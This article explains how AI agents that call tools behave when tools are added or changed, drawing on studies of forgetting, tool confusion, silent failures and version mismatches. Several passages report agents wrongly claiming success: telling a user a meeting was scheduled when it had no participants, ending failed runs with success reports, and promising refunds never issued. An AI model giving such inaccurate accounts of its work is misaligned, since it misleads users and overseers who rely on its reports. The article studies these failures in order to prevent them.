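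Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a strong model from 2024, did almost as well without this training. A shop that uses a current leading model would therefore probably gain little from it, but one that runs its own small model could gain a lot. The method also depends on error messages, so it would miss the payment service's switch to cents, which produces no error.

### What new training erases

Catastrophic forgetting can happen very fast. Qiu and colleagues split 100 skills from Microsoft's TaskBench benchmark into five families and trained Qwen3-8B on them in sequence. At test time the model received only the user's request, with no list or description of skills, and had to produce the whole workflow exactly.

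After training on the language and speech family, the model got between 77% and 84% of that family's requests right, depending on the training method. Within 6 to 10 steps of training on the next family, its accuracy on the earlier one fell to zero.

Much of the lost ability was still in the weights. Qiu and colleagues took a version of the model that failed all 408 requests and added the name of the correct skill to each one, which raised accuracy to 69.9%. The names alone could not have supplied the answers, because the untrained original model scored zero with them. The new training had first made the model unable to match requests to the right skills. More training then damaged the skills themselves. Over the first 20 steps, accuracy with the names supplied fell to 59%, 58% and zero for the three methods.

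An orchestrator that keeps its tools' names and descriptions in context would probably lose less, because the context supplies that link. Reddy B, Chatterjee and Bhatta (2026), in *Trajectory Supervision for Continual Tool-Use Learning in LLMs*, measured milder losses. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on four groups of functions in sequence, and accuracy on earlier groups fell by 10.4 points on average. The accuracy of a second version, which kept earlier calls and results in the prompt, fell by 13.5 points, but from a higher level, and it still finished higher, at 56.9% against 39.2%. This was a student pilot with one training run per version, so the exact figures are uncertain.

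Developers have several ways to limit the damage:

- They can mix old examples into the new training. Xu and colleagues added 50 examples from a first batch of tools while training on a second, and accuracy on the first fell only from 60.6% to 58.3%. In *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026), replaying old examples raised retention by 9.5 to 19.3 points, though on question answering instead of tool calls.
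- They can freeze each family's adapter and train a new one for the next family. Qiu and colleagues did this with a simple word-based classifier that chose the adapter. It picked correctly 93% of the time, and the system averaged 66.0%, within 1.9 points of replaying old examples.
- They can change the training procedure. *CGL* (2026) reports almost no forgetting in agents that learned to operate one category of apps after another through reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain this, since one of the methods that fell to zero in Qiu and colleagues' tests was also reinforcement learning.

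With any of these approaches, the team has to keep either old examples or old adapters, and retest every old tool after each round of training, including tools that nobody changed.

### When to train and when to write a description

| | Description in context | Adapter or token for each tool | Training to read descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a new tool needs | A definition | Example calls (20 to 75 per tool in *ParaTool*) and a training run | A definition |
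| When the model can use it | At the next request | After training and testing | At the next request |
| When the tool changes | Edit the text | Collect new examples and train again | Edit the text |
| Cost per request | The definition's tokens | Very little | The definition's tokens |
| Main risk | The model misreads or ignores the text | Outdated knowledge that nobody can edit, and forgetting | Worse results on tasks unlike the training data |

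The saving per request is small for one tool. At the prices used earlier, a 300-token definition that the provider has already stored costs $0.00015 per request. If collecting examples, training an adapter and testing it cost the shop $500, the shop would recover the money only after more than 3 million requests. It would recover the money much sooner for a tool with 20 pages of documentation, but tool search already keeps most unused definitions out of the context.

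Adapters also add files to manage. *Signals and Queries* (2026) compared two ways of updating a program that matches conversations to catalogue entries. Fine-tuning a small text model for one entry took about 5 seconds on a graphics processor, while refitting a simple classifier on top of a shared, frozen model took about 7 milliseconds. Each fine-tuned model was about 90 megabytes, and each classifier was 12 kilobytes. For the shop's 400 tools, the fine-tuned models would take up 36 gigabytes and the classifiers about 5 megabytes. An orchestrator's adapters also work only with the model they were trained on, so upgrading the model means retraining every adapter.

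Evidence on whether fine-tuning improves results is mixed. In *ParaTool*, adapters scored 4 to 9 points higher than documentation with examples. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, *Inference-Time Distillation* (2025) reports 96% for putting examples in GPT-4.1-mini's prompt and 94% for fine-tuning the same model. The strongest result for training comes from Qiu and colleagues, whose base model scored 34.1% with skill descriptions in context and 69.3% after training with replay. But their test required an exact match with the benchmark's format, which is easier to learn from examples than from a description.

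Training on a particular tool therefore makes sense when the shop runs its own small model, the tool's interface rarely changes, and the model calls it constantly. Parcel tracking might qualify if the shop answers 100,000 tracking questions a day and the courier's interface has not changed in two years. If the shop's tools change often, it makes more sense to train the small model to read tool definitions and recover from errors. The shop usually has little reason to do either kind of training on a leading model from another company, because the provider has already trained it on tool use and may not let customers change its weights.

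A new tool has to start with a description anyway. If the shop records which calls succeed, within a few weeks it may have the 20 to 75 examples an adapter needs. By then it will also know whether the tool has stayed the same long enough to be worth training on.

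## Does adding a tool harm what already worked?

Adding a tool's definition to the context doesn't change the orchestrator's weights, so it can't cause the forgetting that further training does. It can still break tasks that used to work. The model may call the new tool when it should have called an older one or answered directly, and the new definition may distract it on unrelated tasks.

### A second refund tool

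Suppose the shop connects its bookkeeping service, whose server offers `create_refund`, described as "Creates a refund for an order." The tool only records the refund in the accounts. When a customer asks for the $18.50 back, the model now has two tools that seem to fit. Last week it called `issue_refund` for the same request, and the customer got the money. Now, in some conversations, it calls `create_refund`, gets the reply "refund created", and tells the customer the money is on its way, with no error in the logs.

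Two tools that both issue refunds can also interfere with each other. If `get_refund_status` checks only the payment company's records, it will miss a refund made through another service, and the model may pay the customer twice. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* describes a similar problem in an orchestrator that can reach GitHub through a browser, a command line and an MCP server. Switching branches in the browser doesn't switch them in the command line. Microsoft surveyed 1,470 servers and found 775 tools with clashing names, with "search" appearing on 32 servers, but it did not measure how many tasks such overlaps break.

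*On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling* (Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor, 2025) measured how adding related functions affects single calls. It used 200 requests from a standard function-calling test, where the model chose among 2.7 mostly unrelated functions on average. Language models then wrote about three related functions for each request, and a filter removed any that did the same job as the original. All nine models tested did worse with the longer lists. Eight of them lost between 1 and 7.5 points, or 2 to 15 requests. The scores printed for the ninth, Claude 3.5 Haiku, are identical to GPT-4o mini's and don't match the percentages beside them, so they are probably a copying error. Some models picked the wrong function, and others picked the right one but filled in its parameters wrongly, which they had not done with the shorter list.

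Some of these errors would not matter to a user. When asked for Manchester United's position in the Premier League, one model fetched the whole league table instead of the club's ranking. The test counted this as a failure, though the table contained the answer.

In *ToolChoiceConfusion*, Babu and Iyer (2026) tested newer models on 102 simulated calendar, email and file tasks. The models completed 83% of tasks when they could see all 100 tools, including near-duplicates such as `search_emails` and `search_email_ids`, and 99% when a filter showed them only the next tool they needed. The filter used a correct list of what each tool requires and produces, so 99% is a best case. The comparison also doesn't measure the effect of adding a single tool. With all the tools visible, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed 48% of tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4 completed all of them.

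A model can complete every task and still make wrong calls. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite also completed every task with all 100 tools, but it made 1.1 wrong calls per task, and about once in nine tasks it tried to send, change, share or delete something too early. A wrong `create_refund` call does more harm than a wrong search because it leaves a false entry in the accounts, while the search only uses a few tokens.

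Changing models may not reduce unnecessary tool calls much, because models tend to call the same unneeded tools. *OverAct* (2026) compared the excess calls of seven models. On average, both models in a pair called about three quarters of the unneeded tools that either one called (an overlap of 0.76). Most of these calls fetched extra information closely related to the request.

An overlapping tool can also be an improvement. In a telecom task described in *AT-AT*, the existing tool looked up a customer by phone number and returned three phone lines, and the agent sometimes worked on the wrong one. The method added `get_line_by_phone`, which returns the right line directly. With the new tool, the agent succeeded in all 5 trials; without it, the agent had stopped at the wrong line in 7 of 30. The new tool makes sense, but these results are weak evidence for it, because an agent that avoids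 the mistake in 23 of 30 trials would avoid it five times in a row about 26% of the time.

### Definitions the model never uses

A tool's schema can lower a model's scores even if the model never calls the tool. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) tested two small models on questions about images, with and without a tool for zooming in. In a third condition, the models saw the tool's schema but were forbidden to call the tool.

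| Share of questions answered correctly | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Qwen3-VL 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 48.4% | 53.0% |
| Schema shown, calls forbidden | 42.6% | 40.0% |
| Tool available | 42.2% | 61.2% |

Adding the tool's schema to the prompt lowered Qwen3-VL's score by 13.0 points, and using the tool then raised it by 21.2, for a net gain of 8.2. Qwen2.5-VL's score fell by 5.8 points with the schema, and using the tool recovered none of the loss. Part of the drop may come from the odd instruction not to use a tool that the prompt describes.

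Stored procedures can have the same effect. Tank and Nama (2026), in *The Regression Tax*, gave agents libraries of skills for office work. The names and descriptions of the skills stayed in context, and the agent could open the full text. One question asked for the moving average of a customs-duty rate, and the right answer was 37.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got it right without skills. With each of three libraries it answered 38.757%, although it never opened a skill. Tank and Nama suspect that the words "revised" and "customs" in two of the descriptions caused the error. On spreadsheet tasks, though, the unopened descriptions helped far more often than they hurt.

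*Are Tools All We Need?* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm from the calling procedure separately from the benefit of the tool. It gave models school arithmetic problems padded with irrelevant text. Qwen3-32B solved 91.4% by plain reasoning, 78.6% when it had to write in a function-calling format with no tools, 50.9% when it could call a calculator that returned nothing useful, and 75.8% with a working calculator. The calling procedure lowered accuracy by 40.5 points, and the working calculator recovered 24.8 of them. On questions that required looking things up, the overall difference was about one point.

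This harm matters most to a developer giving a model its first tool. The shop's orchestrator already works through tool calls, so adding one more definition does much less harm. The useless calculator may also have misled the model, which would make the procedure look more harmful than it is.

### Calling a tool instead of answering

A customer asks how long they have to return a mug. The shop's instructions specify 30 days, and until now the orchestrator gave that answer. After the shop adds `search_policies`, the model calls it, finds the rules for a different country, and answers 14 days.

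Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, measured this kind of loss on school mathematics. They called a problem easy if a model solved it in at least four of eight attempts without tools, and hard otherwise. With tools available, the average score across six leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, fell from 93.2% to 86.4% on easy problems and rose from 16.4% to 46.0% on hard ones.

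Sorting the problems this way exaggerates both the rise on hard problems and the fall on easy ones. A problem that a model solved five times out of eight partly by luck counts as easy, but the model would tend to score lower on it in a fresh set of attempts, with or without tools. Scores on hard problems would tend to rise for the same reason. This effect is unlikely to account for a rise of 30 points, but it could account for a fair part of a fall of 7.

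In *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), forcing GPT-OSS-120B to search the web improved 154 of the 350 answers it had not got fully right alone, but made 48 of its 150 good answers worse. GPT-5.5 gained little from deciding for itself when to search. It scored 0.85 without search and 0.85 when it made that decision, searching for 32% of the questions. Choosing the better of the two answers each time would have scored 0.94, though no real system could reach that figure because it relies on seeing both results first.

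Telling the model to use tools sparingly is a poor fix. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that such prompts also suppressed calls on hard tasks that needed them. A better fix would be for the shop to state in the `search_policies` description which questions the instructions already answer.

### Supplied but not used

*Screenshots or Tools?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest experiment on adding tools to a working agent. Its agents operated a desktop computer by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. The researchers then added 120 MCP tools for common applications, including one that could set a spreadsheet cell in a single call. At each step, a keyword search put up to 18 of the tools in context. The researchers ran 309 tasks five times with two versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model, one that writes out its reasoning before acting and one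 that doesn't.

| | Reasoning model | Non-reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed with screenshots only | 30.5% | 25.4% |
| Tasks completed with tools added | 34.5% | 19.5% |
| Tasks in which it called a tool | 55 | 32 |
| Tasks it wrongly reported as finished (tools added) | 67 | 102 |

The same tools therefore helped one model by 4.0 points and hurt the other by 5.9, and both changes were larger than chance would easily produce. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the two versions differ in more than their written reasoning, so the experiment doesn't prove that reasoning caused the different results.

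Tools could have helped in 230 of the 309 tasks, but the reasoning model called one in only 55 (24% of the 230). For the media player VLC, 16 of 17 tasks had a suitable tool, but neither model ever called one. According to Fan and colleagues, *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, found that even strong models called tools in only 36.3% of tasks.

The non-reasoning model lost about 18 tasks on average, about 14 of them in applications where it never called a tool. The image editor GIMP had no tools in this test, yet the model's score there fell from 57.7% to 34.6%. Wrong calls can't explain that drop, but the changed text in the model's context might. The reasoning model gained about 12 tasks, and nearly half of that gain also came from applications where it made no calls. Fan and colleagues attribute these changes to the altered prompt and ordinary variation between runs.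 A tool's effect on the total score can therefore differ considerably from the effect of its calls.

Fan and colleagues trained the reasoning model with a reward for successful calls, which raised its use of tools in spreadsheet tasks from 3% to 33% but did not change its accuracy on tasks outside the training set. Nearly all the calls ran without error, but none of 23 find-and-replace calls or 16 format conversions did what the task needed. The server reported success even when a search pattern matched nothing.

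Giving the shop's orchestrator `issue_store_credit` is therefore only the start. Suppose store credit was the best option for 40 customers in a week, but the model called the tool for only 12 of them and issued the right amount to 10. The 28 missed customers suggest a problem with the tool's description or the search, and the two wrong amounts suggest a problem with the parameters. A success rate of 10 out of 12 calls would leave out the missed customers, who are the bigger problem.

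### Counting what breaks

To find out whether a new tool does harm, the shop can collect 400 old tasks whose right outcome it knows and run them before and after the addition. Each task then falls into one of four groups:

| | Succeeds after | Fails after |
|---|---|---|
| **Succeeded before** | 338 | 22 |
| **Failed before** | 10 | 30 |

The number of successful tasks fell from 360 to 348 out of 400, a net loss of 3 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether a loss like this could be due to chance. It uses only the 32 tasks whose outcome changed. If the new tool made no difference, each of these tasks would be equally likely to change in either direction.

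```
McNemar's statistic = (newly failed − newly succeeded)
                      / √(newly failed + newly succeeded)

                    = (22 − 10) / √32  =  12 / 5.66  =  2.1
```

A value above 1.96 would come up less than 5% of the time by chance, so 2.1 suggests real harm, though only just. The formula is approximate. It gives a 3.4% chance of a split at least this uneven, while an exact coin-toss calculation gives 5.0%. Comparing 90% with 87% as if they came from different tasks would give a statistic of only 1.3 and probably miss the loss.

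If the test requires a call to `issue_refund`, it will count a correct refund through a new tool as a failure, so the shop should instead check whether the customer got the right amount. *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated* (2026) reports the same fault in benchmarks for tool search. In another case of faulty marking, Tank and Nama found that 226 of 663 spreadsheets marked wrong contained correct formulas that the marking program couldn't calculate.

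Tank and Nama ran this kind of before-and-after test on 486 office tasks, using three combinations of model and agent software and three skill libraries for each. Across all comparisons, there were 553 new successes and 324 new failures, so the losses cancelled 59% of the gains. Every library made some tasks fail that had succeeded without it. After correction for multiple comparisons, the net change was statistically significant in only 3 of 18 comparisons, all with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on spreadsheets. The libraries also drew on the agents' failures on the same tasks, which probably overstates the gains.

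Adding skills can harm a stronger model as much as a weaker one. *SkillAligner* (2026) reports that skills broke previously solved tasks at a rate of 10.3% for Qwen3-8B and 11.4% for the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The balance of gains to losses can be better than in Tank and Nama's tests, however. In *Learning by Doing* (2026), skills built only from confirmed successes gained 73 to 94 tasks and lost 14 to 32 in each comparison on one benchmark.

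### Why one run is not enough

A model can succeed at a task on one run and fail it on the next with nothing changed. Suppose 60 of the shop's 400 tasks succeed half the time and the rest always give the same result. Two runs of the unchanged system would then differ on about 30 tasks, 15 in each direction. McNemar's test accounts for such flips in assessing the net loss, but it doesn't show which of the 22 new failures the tool caused. Tank and Nama ran each task once per condition, so some of their 324 losses, and some of their gains, are surely random flips.

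If the shop runs every task five times before adding the tool and five times after, a task that goes from five successes to none is almost certainly broken, and the shop can read its logs to see whether the model called the new tool. Repeated runs also make the net result steadier. In this example, chance typically shifts it by about 5.5 tasks with single runs and 2.4 with five. The shop should compare each task's success rate before and after, because 400 tasks run five times are still only 400 different tasks.

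A test of whether a new tool does harm should rerun the tasks that failed before as well as those that succeeded. Rerunning only the successes can reveal losses but not gains, and some of those losses may occur because the earlier success was lucky, not because the tool did harm.

Some mistakes are too costly to judge by an average, such as paying a refund twice. If the shop sees none in 300 runs, the true rate could still be about 1%. This is the rule of three:

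```
chance of n clean runs at failure rate p  =  (1 − p)^n
(1 − 0.01)^300  =  0.049, or about 5%

so after n clean runs, p could still be as high as about 3 / n
```

At 10,000 refunds a month, a 1% rate of duplicate refunds means 100 double payments. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand takes about 3,000 test runs without a duplicate. The runs need to cover different cases, because repeating 30 conversations ten times each reveals little about other conversations. For a mistake like this, it is easier to have the payment service refuse a second refund on the same order.

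### Two results, not one

Suppose the shop also writes 100 new tasks that need store credit. The old system fails all of them, and the new one completes 85. The success rate across all 500 tasks rises from 72.0% to 86.6%, which hides the 3-point loss on the 400 old tasks.

The pooled figure also depends on how many new tasks the shop chose to write. If only 2% of real customers want store credit, the tool gains 0.02 × 85 = 1.7 points on them and loses 0.98 × 3 = 2.9 points on everyone else, a net loss of 1.2 points. The tool improves the service overall only if more than about 3.4% of customers want store credit, and the shop can calculate that threshold only if it has recorded the results on old and new tasks separately.

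## What goes wrong when a known tool changes?

Adding a tool does not change the existing ones, but when the payment company changes `issue_refund`, everything the orchestrator has stored about that tool can become wrong at once.

### Where the old version survives

A model can keep using the tool interface it learned in training even when the prompt contains the new one. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, trained models to do simulated household tasks with 13 tools, then changed the interface but not what the tools did. In the milder change, `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")` became `NavigateTo(destination="drawer 1")`. In the stronger one, the 13 tools merged into 5, and the same call became `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")`.

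The prompt described the new tools correctly in both cases. Even so, the performance of models trained with one-line descriptions dropped drastically after the stronger change, although they had done well on the original interface. Models trained with more guidance, such as a list of the tools usable at each step, adapted better. The simulator could compute that list, but a shop's software usually can't.

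When a tool changes, a saved tool list is wrong only until the client fetches a new one. Stored notes and old conversations are harder to correct because they aren't refreshed this way, so they keep showing a call that worked before the change.

A call can also go stale between the time the model writes it and the time it runs. Suppose the model writes a call at 10:00 to refund $300, with `amount` set to 300. At 10:30, the payment company starts reading `amount` as cents. When a manager approves the $300 refund at 11:00, the customer receives $3. Refreshing the tool list at 10:31 would not help, because the model has already written the call.

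### Loud and silent failures

A loud failure returns an error the model can react to, such as "unknown tool". In a silent failure, the service accepts the call but does the wrong thing or returns a wrong value.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how differently agents handle these two kinds of failure. Six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel and managing files, and in most runs the test software injected one fault. Another model judged from the agent's next words whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

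| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Run ended in the same state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so only the missing tool clearly did damage by that measure. The measure can miss harm from wrong values, which scored 60.4%, because it only tracks changes to the simulated environment. An agent that reads a wrong refund status and repeats it to the customer doesn't change that environment.

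Reasoning models were no safer than their non-reasoning counterparts. They detected problems 9.3 points less often, changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and recovered about equally often. For one pair of models, Kraishan added a line to the prompt asking them to check every result, which made no measurable difference. All six models tested are at least a year old.

Software that withholds a suspect value from the model is safer than software that only warns about it. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), agents still gave wrong answers 70.1% of the time after a warning about a suspect result. Explicitly allowing the answer "cannot be determined" cut this to 18.2%, and withholding the value cut it to 1.7%. However, some tasks then go unanswered. With a quarter of results faulty, the paper's system answered 67% of tasks.

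Tool owners can also make failures easier to notice. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cites SilentProbe, a test of production services. Of 61 rules stated only in prose, 44 failed silently, compared with none of the 111 rules that software could check. Four of five services ignored a parameter they didn't recognise.

The payment company could use this when it switches to cents, by replacing the required parameter `amount` with a required `amount_cents`. An old call would then fail with an error because it lacks a required field, and the customer would face a short delay instead of receiving 18 cents.

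### What a single call survives

Changes that break the schema are the easier kind to repair. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* tested three changes that don't alter what a tool does: outdated examples or promotional wording in the description, renamed or reordered parameters, and similar tools added beside the right one. It used 300 conversations from DICE-BENCH, where the details of a request are spread over a group chat, and 200 single requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL).

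The researchers applied each change separately on DICE-BENCH, with the open model Qwen3.5-9B.

| Change to the interface | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 76.0% | 74.7% |
| Parameters | 76.7% | 76.0% |
| One similar tool added | 75.7% | 71.0% |
| All three | 76.3% | 71.3% |

The score before the change should be the same in every row, but it varies by a point between runs, so the drops of 1.3 and 0.7 points could be noise. The extra tool caused nearly all the damage. Renaming a parameter hardly matters when the model reads the new name in its prompt and has no earlier call to copy.

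The paper's remedy is a small program around the model that checks each call against the current schema. If a call is invalid, the program sends back a list of the errors and requests one correction. If the model does not name a tool, the program first prompts it to choose one.

| Model and test | Correct after the changes | Correct after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, DICE-BENCH | 71.7% | 81.3% |
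| Qwen3.5-9B, BFCL | 58.0% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, BFCL | 63.5% | 84.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout, BFCL | 63.5% | 66.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, BFCL | 84.0% | 86.0% |

Qwen3.5-9B reached only 72.7% and 61.0% when asked again without the list of errors, so the feedback mattered more than the second attempt. On BFCL, 12 of the 45 corrections fixed mistakes that the model also made with the original interface, so some of the gain is unrelated to changed tools. Llama 4 Scout gained little because it often left out the tool's name. For the fourth open model, Mistral Small 3.2, repair fixed 8 of 12 failures on DICE-BENCH, but this is a best case because the repair step received the right tool in advance. Repair used 33% more tokens on DICE-BENCH and 47% more on BFCL.

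The main weakness is that the researchers invented the changes. They compared their changes with 11 entries in the public change logs of Notion and Stripe. Six matched, three were similar, and two were larger restructurings that the test left out. The test also left out new types and new lists of allowed values. The repair step would also miss the switch from dollars to cents, since the old calls still fit the schema.

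### Remembered interface, supplied text

A model may remember an interface from training that contradicts the documentation in its prompt. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking 11 models to write a short program for each of 270 real changes to eight Python libraries, all from versions released after December 2023.

With only a short note about the change, 74.6% of the programs adopted it at least partly, and 42.6% of those ran. With the full documentation in the prompt, 66.4% ran. Having the models reason beforehand and review their own code added about 11 percentage points. Outdated knowledge was only part of the problem, since 16.4% of the programs that didn't adopt the change used the old interface, while 42.1% left the function out. The models tested, such as CodeLlama and GPT-4o mini, are several generations old.

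Xu and colleagues built a small calendar, task list and mail service and used it to test models from 2026, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash. When the documentation was complete and the conversation contained no earlier use of the tool, the models succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks. When the documentation gave only the range of a number, the models relied on convention. They were right in every run where January was month 1, but in only 40% of runs where it was month 0.

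Current models therefore mostly follow the supplied text when it settles the question and nothing else in the context contradicts it. However, the invented services tested the models' conventions, not their memory of a famous interface, and there is less evidence on how current models handle the latter. Further training doesn't replace the supplied text. In *NovelAPIBench* (2026), fine-tuning helped with unfamiliar interfaces mainly when the prompt also included their documentation.

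### When the agent has done it before

An agent can repeat a call that worked earlier even after it receives the tool's new definition. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, an agent scheduled a meeting and listed the participants under `attendees`. The service then renamed that field to `guests`. At the next request, the agent received the new definition but still wrote `attendees`. The service accepted the call, ignored the unknown field, and stored a meeting with no participants. The agent then told the user that it had scheduled the event.

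The researchers ran six models on the same tasks with three kinds of history.

| Earlier task in the conversation | Complete documentation | Documentation gives only a number's range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% to 100% | 63% |
| On the current version | 100% | 100% |
| On the old version | 26% to 49% | 23% |

Experience with the old version was worse than no experience. The 49% came from tests in which the definition listed the new field. One model's reasoning acknowledged that the schema no longer contained a field, but the model kept it anyway, writing, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same." With complete documentation, 347 of the 348 failed runs ended with a report of success.

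Success with an out-of-date history fell as the number of earlier tasks grew, from 46% after one to 33% after three and 26% after ten. Moving the experience out of the conversation into a memory file, retrieved notes or a skill reduced the loss from 53 points to between 20 and 30. Some loss remained because most of the memory files recorded the old field or value.

Xu and colleagues then tried several additions to the agent's context.

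| Addition | Success, complete documentation | Success, range only |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 23% |
| Version numbers and a notice that the service has changed | 50% | |
| System message: check the documentation before writing | 29% | |
| The same instruction beside the user's request | 99% | 25% |
| Instruction to read back the stored result and correct it | 91% | 69% |

The placement of the instruction mattered a great deal. When it was in the system message, agents followed it on the earlier task but almost never on the final one. Reading back the result was the only countermeasure that also worked when the documentation was incomplete, but it took 6.5 to 10.6 model calls per task instead of about three.

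The agents corrected a wrong calendar entry after reading it, but some actions can't be corrected. If the payment company switched from cents to dollars, an agent sending 1850 for the cracked mug would refund $1,850 instead of $18.50, and reading the result would reveal the error only after the money was gone. The shop's program would have to check each refund before sending it and refuse any larger than the order.

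Agents also copied useful steps from earlier work. When the researchers wrote the earlier task themselves and included a step that read back the result, 84% of agents repeated that step, and success with the old version rose to 88%. Notes that store the check along with the call would probably help the shop's orchestrator in the same way.

These were small services with one change each, and none of the six models was among the strongest available. Results also varied by model. Qwen3.8-Flash read back every write and nearly always recovered.

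### The same call, private or public

A correct call can go wrong even when the model has read the right definition. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) gives a clear example from GitHub's MCP server, whose `create_repository` tool has an optional `private` parameter. Omitting that parameter creates a public repository in version 1.3 but a private one in version 1.4.

Suppose a model reads the definition from version 1.4 and wants a private repository. It correctly sends only the name:

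```json
{"name": "project-x"}
```

The effect depends on which version runs the call.

| Definition the model read | Version that ran the call | Repository |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.4 | Private, as intended |
| 1.4 | 1.3 | Public, though the model wanted it private |
| 1.3 | 1.3 | Public, as intended |
| 1.3 | 1.4 | Private, though the model wanted it public |

The dangerous mismatch occurs when the model has read a newer definition but an older server handles the call. Ordinary operations can cause this. An operator may undo an upgrade while the call waits for approval, or old and new copies of the server may run side by side during a gradual upgrade. With two copies of each version and every request routed evenly at random, a quarter of the calls would combine the new definition with the old behaviour. The arguments are valid and the approval matches the call, but MCP's ordinary call message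 does not identify the version that the model read about.

Kim and Kang also tested a hosted model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with an invented tool whose default changed while the call waited for permission. All 12 waiting calls ran with the new default, even though the server had sent a notice that its tools had changed.

Comparing the old and new definitions would expose GitHub's changed default. But a tool's behavior can also change while its definition stays the same, and fetching the tool list again would not reveal that. A reference server for Git, the version-control program, had the same relevant definition before and after a patch. The older version treated a certain argument as a command option and created a file, while the patched version rejected the argument. Similarly, DBHub, a database server, let a call change data in read-only mode in version 0.22.2 but refused the same call in version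 0.22.6.

The proposed remedy, formation-consistent dispatch, ties each call to the version the model read about. A gateway between the orchestrator and the servers handles each call in four steps:

1. It attaches a signed record of the server's exact version and configuration to each tool definition. The orchestrator's software keeps this record, and the model never sees it.
2. When the model writes a call, the software stores the record with it. It may also name one replacement version, but only if an analysis of that version's code shows that this particular call would stay within its permitted effects.
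3. The gateway sends the call to the original version while that version is available. Once it has fully retired, the gateway may use the named replacement. Otherwise it refuses the call, and the model has to write a new one.
4. A final check confirms the server's identity just before the action takes effect.

The researchers compared this with simpler policies. They prepared six calls under version 1.4, three with an explicit `private: true` and three without it, then retired that version and made 1.3 the only replacement.

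| Policy | Explicit calls completed | Calls without `private` completed | Public by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original version only, or refuse all | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Allow all | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 |
| Formation-consistent dispatch | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |

On one machine, the remedy took about 0.03 milliseconds to attach the record and 0.3 milliseconds to run the final check. In a cloud setup with several copies of the gateway, it added about 10 milliseconds per call. With 32 calls at once, throughput fell to 62.7% of the unprotected system's.

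Human work is the larger burden. For each tool, an expert has to write and review a code profile, which defines the effects the analysis can recognise. Four profiles handled 29 of 32 releases without changes, and the other three releases needed a person because developers had reorganised the code. Calls also stop if the gateway's version registry is down.

The method suits a company that runs its own servers. The shop can't inspect the payment company's code or control which version handles its requests, but it can have its program explicitly set every option that matters, as `private: true` does here, and let pending approvals expire after a few minutes. Neither precaution protects against a change of units.

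### Noticing a change nobody announced

When a tool changes without producing an error or a new description, an agent has to infer the change from its results. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability with hidden rules instead of tools. In each of 256 episodes, the agent saw cases described by several numbers and chose one of four actions. A hidden rule determined which action earned the highest reward, and the agent could try out cases of its own to learn the rule. At some point the rule changed without notice. One number stopped affecting the reward, another began to affect it, and the effect of a third reversed.

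Scores ran from 0 for random choice to 100 for the best possible choices. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.3 overall and GPT-6 Sol scored 61.9. Six of the eight models did clearly better than chance before the change, and they lost 26.9 points on average immediately after it. In the last two batches of cases, all six were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level.

In 36.3% of the episodes where the comparison was possible, the agent described the same rule before and after the change. Agents also found it harder to notice that a number's effect had reversed than that a different number now mattered. For example, a priority scale might reverse so that 4 is the most urgent instead of 1.

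The average score fell by 2.0 points when the agents were forced to try more cases. This suggests that they chose uninformative cases, though the researchers did not measure this directly. A real tool usually offers more clues than these rules did, such as field names and a change log, so the size of the drop may differ for real tools.

### Repairs that pass the check

The repair can go wrong even after someone notices a change. *Accepted but Wrong* covers 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js and the database program SQLite. In one, a program that used to print `Priority.HIGH` prints `3` after an upgrade, without reporting an error.

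The researchers built 73 repair tasks. In most of them, a repair meant choosing among documented pieces of code, so they could run every possible repair and count how many wrong ones each pre-release check would let through.

| Inputs used in the check | Wrong repairs released | Correct repairs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Typical inputs | 41.0% | 1.0% |
| Plus one edge case written from the release note | 6.5% | 1.0% |
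| Plus up to three inputs that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote from the release note | 7.0% | 1.0% |

The 41.0% figure depends on which wrong repairs were available, and with a larger set it was 27.8%. The edge case still cut the latter figure to 4.5%. The edge case was less effective against wrong programs that the researchers selected for matching the old output on typical inputs, and 16.8% of those passed.

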